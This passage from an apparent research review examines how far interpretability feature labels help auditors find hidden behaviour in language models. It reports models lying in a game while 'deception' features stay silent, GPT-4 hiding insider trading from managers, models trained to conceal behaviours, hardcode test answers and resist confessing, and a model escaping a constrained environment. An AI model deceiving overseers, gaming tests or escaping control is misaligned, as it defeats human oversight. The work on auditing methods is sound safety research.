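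Both sides can be right, because Morcos and colleagues measured importance to the whole task and the later studies measured importance to particular classes. Deleting a unit that detects beds should have little effect on average, since most images contain no beds. If deleting it hurt performance on every class, that would be a reason to doubt the label "beds".

These deletions don't show whether a network needs to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that a deletion tests a network that was trained with the unit present. Later researchers therefore discouraged selectivity during training, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning early in training.

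### What each intervention supports

The best evidence that a label describes normal operation comes from small changes on text where the component is already active, with effects limited to the labelled concept. Other interventions support weaker conclusions:

| Intervention and result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Lowering a component where it is naturally active changes the labelled behaviour and little else | The component normally contributes to that behaviour |
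| Patching the residual stream from another natural run changes the behaviour, and the effect survives removing the unused part | The model probably uses that information |
| Steering beyond the usual range, or on text where the component is silent, produces the behaviour | The component can be made to produce it |
| Patching along a trained direction inside an MLP layer works, but patching the whole layer does not | The model has a pathway that it may never use |
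| Removing the component does great damage overall | The model depends on it, or its removal upset a balance between components |
| Removing the component does nothing | Very little, unless the researcher has ruled out compensation and checked specific cases |

The value that replaces an activation also needs checking. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks than replacing them with zero, perhaps because those units are often at zero and rarely near their average.

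In the invented example from the start, raising the feature made the model leave out facts when it answered ordinary questions, so the feature can make the model withhold information. To show that it normally does so, the researcher would need conversations in which the feature is active without intervention and the model leaves something out. The researcher could then lower the feature to a level it reaches in similar conversations. If the missing facts return and answers to unrelated questions stay the same, "withholds information" is a reasonable label. If the facts stay missing, the label could still be right, because another component may have taken over.

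## What labels have contributed to audits for hidden behaviour

To test whether lowering a feature's activation brings back the missing facts, an auditor must first find that feature among thousands or millions of others. Labels make this search possible. Auditors can also use them to guess what a model might be hiding, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that it is hiding something.

Different mistakes matter most in each of these uses. In a search for words such as "conceal", an irrelevant result takes only a minute to read, but the auditor may never find a relevant feature that the search misses. When an auditor reads labels for ideas, the worst label is one that names the right topic but not the behaviour, since the auditor may then spend hours asking about the topic and find nothing wrong. When a label serves as evidence, a false alarm could lead a developer to retrain or hold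 back a harmless model, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that a model is honest because a "deception" feature is inactive.

### Lying while the "deception" features are silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives an invented record of the first five rounds and part of the sixth, and learns that it is the Fascist Leader. The other players are about to vote on it and demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and an honest answer would probably lose the game.

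All 38 models lied at least once, but the rates varied, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 games. The researchers played between 2 and 30 games with each model, too few to compare most of them. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the game doesn't show that they lie without encouragement. This matters less for a test of labels, which only needs clear lies.

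The researchers searched the labels of Gemma 2's SAE features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The other features were also inactive on some examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers.

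The sentence "I am a Liberal" contains nothing about deception, and it is a lie only because of something the model read much earlier. A feature that responds to stories of betrayal would therefore not be expected to fire on it, even if the feature's label is accurate.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 features, many with labels about deception, on a scale from −1, which suppresses a feature, to +1, which maximises it. Llama kept claiming to be a snail, even when they lowered the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" as far as possible. However, lowering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

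If Llama's deception features were as inactive as Gemma's, this second failure adds little to the first, because suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. Changing a feature did sometimes affect honesty, however. Maximising one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Maximising another produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies, but it was labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which an auditor looking for features that affect honesty would not have searched for.

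### Wrong labels, wrong features or too many features

DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test why the labels failed. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or that lying may depend on computations spread across the model.

If the labels are wrong, some feature tracks lying but has a label about something else. A researcher could look for it by running the same game with the model assigned to the Liberals, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. The words would be identical in both games, and any feature consistently more active in one game should get a new label. The feature might only represent "assigned to the Fascists", so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with other kinds of lie.

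The labels may also be accurate while the features have little influence on the output, as Arad and colleagues found for many features. Their output score might not help here, because lies have no distinctive vocabulary. A model that says "I am a Snail" uses the same words whether or not it is one.

Lying could also depend on many features, each with a small effect. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but it also badly damaged the model's coherence, so the model may have stopped lying only because it could no longer write sensible sentences. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind the lies may be so bound up with playing the game that nobody can remove one without the other. Arad and colleagues steered only one feature at a time and regard combinations as an open problem, so their results don't help settle whether lying depends on many features.

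A second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* was more encouraging. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and compared the SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two kinds of response formed separate clusters on a map of the activations, even when the features had no labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern of activations may reveal risks that individual labels miss.

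But this comparison was between trading and refusing, whereas the game was about lying. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". An order to buy shares includes a quantity and a refusal usually doesn't, so the labels explain the separation rather well, and the separation has little to do with deception. With about 65,000 features and only 149 responses, some features would also separate the groups by chance. The natural next step would be to test whether the whole set of activations can separate true from false claims in the game.

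### An auditor who doesn't know what to look for

DeLeeuw and colleagues knew that the model was lying, whereas Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much various tools help an auditor who has to discover what is wrong. They trained models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another withholds information from users who might harm animals.

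The main study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of training them in and two ways of preventing confessions. The researchers trained in each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then taught the model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, which also penalised confessions.

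The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each tool was used in 896 audits, 16 per target model.

The SAE tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts and took the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens where these features had no common theme. The tool was therefore unlikely to reveal a behaviour with a rare trigger.

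Overall success rates for some of the tools were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
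| Having the target continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. As a group, the five tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the milder method of training against confessions. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three or four points.

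Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which the SAE tool helped a lot. The target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool showed features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the auditor to question the target about AI policy until the bias emerged.

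If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose this example from 56 models, and the model was one of 12 they had used to develop and adjust their tools. Three other tools, which did not rely on labels, led the auditor to the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

The labels for another target model were just as relevant but did not help. This model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. One feature the tool reported had a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave the model an impossible problem.

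Both labels named a topic. That was enough for the bias about regulation, because a model with such a bias will reveal it if the auditor keeps asking about regulation. Hardcoding, however, appears only when a problem is impossible, and a label about input formats gives the auditor no reason to try an impossible problem. A description of the feature's effect might have come closer to identifying the hardcoding, but only if the feature contributed to it and wasn't just responding to the format of the problem.

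In a third case, the target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the target's internals helped. Having the target write users' messages helped in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A set of 50 generic prompts would probably not have included this trigger.

Honesty steering did the most harm. The steering direction was the model's activations on honest responses minus those on dishonest ones, and the auditor saw each answer with and without steering. "Honesty" is in effect a causal label for this direction, and it was misleading because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted effort investigating.

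A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same labels, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of tool design to matter less as agents improve. The failure on hardcoding seems avoidable, since an experienced programmer who read that label might well think to try an impossible problem. But even a better auditor could not have read labels for features that the 50 prompts never activated.

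### Generic prompts and trigger prompts

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of prompts matters. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. Their SAE experiment covered 12 variants of Google's Gemma 3 1B, seven with the food quirk and five with the submarine quirk.

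The researchers ran each variant on 50 generic prompts unrelated to its quirk and 20 prompts about the quirk's usual trigger. For the submarine models, the trigger prompts were about military subjects but didn't mention submarines. The researchers then listed up to 150 features, ranked either by activation or by how much their activation had risen from the original Gemma. A language model that knew the quirk read each feature's label on Neuronpedia and judged whether it was relevant. On trigger prompts, only labels about the reaction to the trigger counted, so "submarines" was relevant but "armies" was not.

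Some labels will seem relevant by accident. To estimate how many, the researchers scored the food models for labels about submarines and the military, and the submarine models for labels about food. From these scores they calculated a noise floor, a level that accidental matches should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how many variants exceeded it when the researchers ranked features by their change from the original model:

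| Prompts | Measure | Submarine variants above the floor | Food variants above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Share of active features with relevant labels | 1 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Generic | Share of total activation from those features | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Trigger | Share of active features with relevant labels | 5 of 5 | 0 of 7 |
| Trigger | Share of total activation from those features | 5 of 5 | 1 of 7 |

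The single success in the first row is very weak evidence. If all 12 variants were pure noise, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one exceeded a floor set at this level, and this one barely did, with 6.2 per cent of features against 5.7. The floor also matters to anyone who reads labels for ideas, because an auditor with a false suspicion could read 100 labels and find five or six that seem to support it.

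Trigger prompts worked much better for the submarine quirk, but an auditor can write them only after guessing that something is wrong with how the model treats military subjects. They hardly worked for the food quirk, which was also much weaker. In the versions trained on another small model, OLMo 2, the food quirk appeared in about 12 per cent of relevant responses, compared with about 80 per cent for the submarine quirk.

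Ranking features by activation alone was misleading. On trigger prompts, even the original Gemma exceeded the noise floor for both quirks, presumably because questions about dinner activate features for Italian food in any model. An auditor who saw those labels could have wrongly concluded that the unaltered model favoured Italian food. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* also ranked features by activation, using generic prompts, which may partly explain why it achieved so little.

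Comparing a model with a suitable earlier version avoids this mistake. Developers usually have such a version, but outside auditors may not.

These results come from one SAE with 16,384 features on very small models, and each noise floor is based on only seven scores. The judge also knew the quirk, which makes the test easier than a real audit. Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from SAEs on generic prompts and left them out of their main comparison.

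That comparison also tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time when researchers had trained the quirk into the model directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time when the model had picked it up by imitating the answers of another quirky model. The two groups of models showed their quirks about equally often. This is another reason for caution about model organisms, since a tool that works on an artificially trained model may fail on one that acquired the same behaviour in a different way.

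### Starting from a known difference

Labels have been more useful when researchers already had an example of the behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features responsible in four open models.

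They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. They ran both copies on 44 prompts and calculated, for every feature i,

Δᵢ = (average activation in the harmful-advice copy) − (average activation in the good-advice copy)

Features that respond to general medical language should rise in both copies and largely cancel out. For each field, the researchers took the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. They read labels from Neuronpedia or had GPT-5 mini write them from the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Most labels were unrelated to misalignment. Others mentioned jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation, and from these they chose about 30 features per model to steer.

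About a fifth of the chosen features made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on prompts meant to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with this feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on harmful advice.

The size of a feature's shift did not predict the effect of steering it, but the labels did to some extent. The researchers also steered 50 features in each of three models, picked at random from the same pool of strongly shifted features. At the most effective strength, steering random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for features chosen by label. This is the best evidence here for labels based on strong activations, although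 four out of five of the chosen features failed.

Labels may explain only part of the success. The researchers also preferred features that had shifted in more than one field, which could indicate that a feature is important regardless of its label. They tried extra steering strengths on promising features, so some had more chances to reach a high score.

A feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that caused it in a particular model. Vetter and colleagues tested this by lowering the chosen features in the models trained on harmful advice. Lowering one Gemma 2 feature, associated with declarations of megalomania, cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent in all three fields. But lowering the features that had produced misalignment most effectively when raised in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, so an auditor who had only raised these features would have identified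 the wrong ones as the cause.

They also ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The strongest examples therefore showed what the features respond to, but not what kind of training would cause the misalignment.

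Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, also started from a contrast, but first removed whatever the suspect model had in common with others. They trained a shared set of features, the atlas, on four models. For a fifth model, they fitted a simple linear map D from the atlas's activations z to the model's own internal state h, and kept what was left over:

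r = h − Dz

A small SAE trained on r should contain features for whatever is unusual about the fifth model. Dz already captures most of the common features, such as those for the format of an assistant's reply, so auditors have fewer of them to look through.

Wu and Che planted three objectives, each in a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 7B. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected transcripts in which the model pursued its objective and others in which it didn't, then ranked features by the difference in activation between the two sets. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. For the dessert brand, the contexts that most strongly activated the top features included phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse", so the label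 was obvious.

The atlas's advantage over simpler methods may matter less in practice than it seems. In the Mistral comparison, the first relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a method that compares two models. An auditor who read the top 20 features from any of the three methods would usually have found a relevant one.

Wu and Che treated feature labels as hypotheses and tested them by suppressing the top six features together while the model wrote its answer. Without suppression, the planted objective appeared in every relevant answer. As suppression increased, the share of these answers containing it fell to 0.588, then 0.050, then 0.0. Suppressing the same features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

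This shows that the features, or something they overlap with, are involved in expressing the objective. It is weaker evidence about side effects, because on the control prompts the researchers measured how often the objective appeared, and that rate was already zero before suppression. They acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, which would also stop a model from recommending a dessert.

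In an uncontrolled case, Wu and Che found a group of features in Qwen 2.5 associated with emergency powers, restrictions on the media and putting public order before individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, and had almost no effect on answers to 100 unrelated prompts about subjects such as mathematics and cooking. However, the features were unusual only in that the four other models in the comparison lacked them, and a different set of models might have shared them.

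In the planted cases, the researchers needed transcripts that already displayed the objective, and anyone who read them would have noticed the behaviour. The features helped to locate and confirm the mechanism behind it.

### Labelled features in system cards

Developers also use labelled features to examine their own models before release. Anthropic carried out a wide-ranging alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview for the model's 2026 system card, which reports its safety evaluations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

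Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify the features that mattered most. This method usually multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes as the activation rises. If the activation is 6 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the score of some action, the attribution is 1.2, an estimate of how much the score would fall without the feature. One calculation covers every feature, so the method takes much less compute than ablating them one at a time, but it assumes that the effect stays proportional as the activation falls to zero.

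A high attribution is evidence that a feature influenced the action, but the feature's label may describe only the text that activates it. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" could contribute to a file deletion because the model is trying to hide something, or because the surrounding text resembles a thriller. A reader would need to see the examples behind the label, including those that activate the feature weakly, to judge whether it fits. Someone can also alter a model so that its labels are misleading.

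The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* mentions features for concealment and strategic manipulation alongside behaviour by earlier versions of the model. In one case, the model escaped from a constrained environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites. People could see that this was a problem without any labels. The features might help explain why the model did it, but that is harder to establish.

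A useful comparison would be to show the model a log of the same actions, presented as another system's work. If the "avoiding suspicion" feature were just as active while the model read the log, it would probably represent concealment by anyone. Its activity during the original incident would then be weak evidence that the model itself meant to conceal anything.
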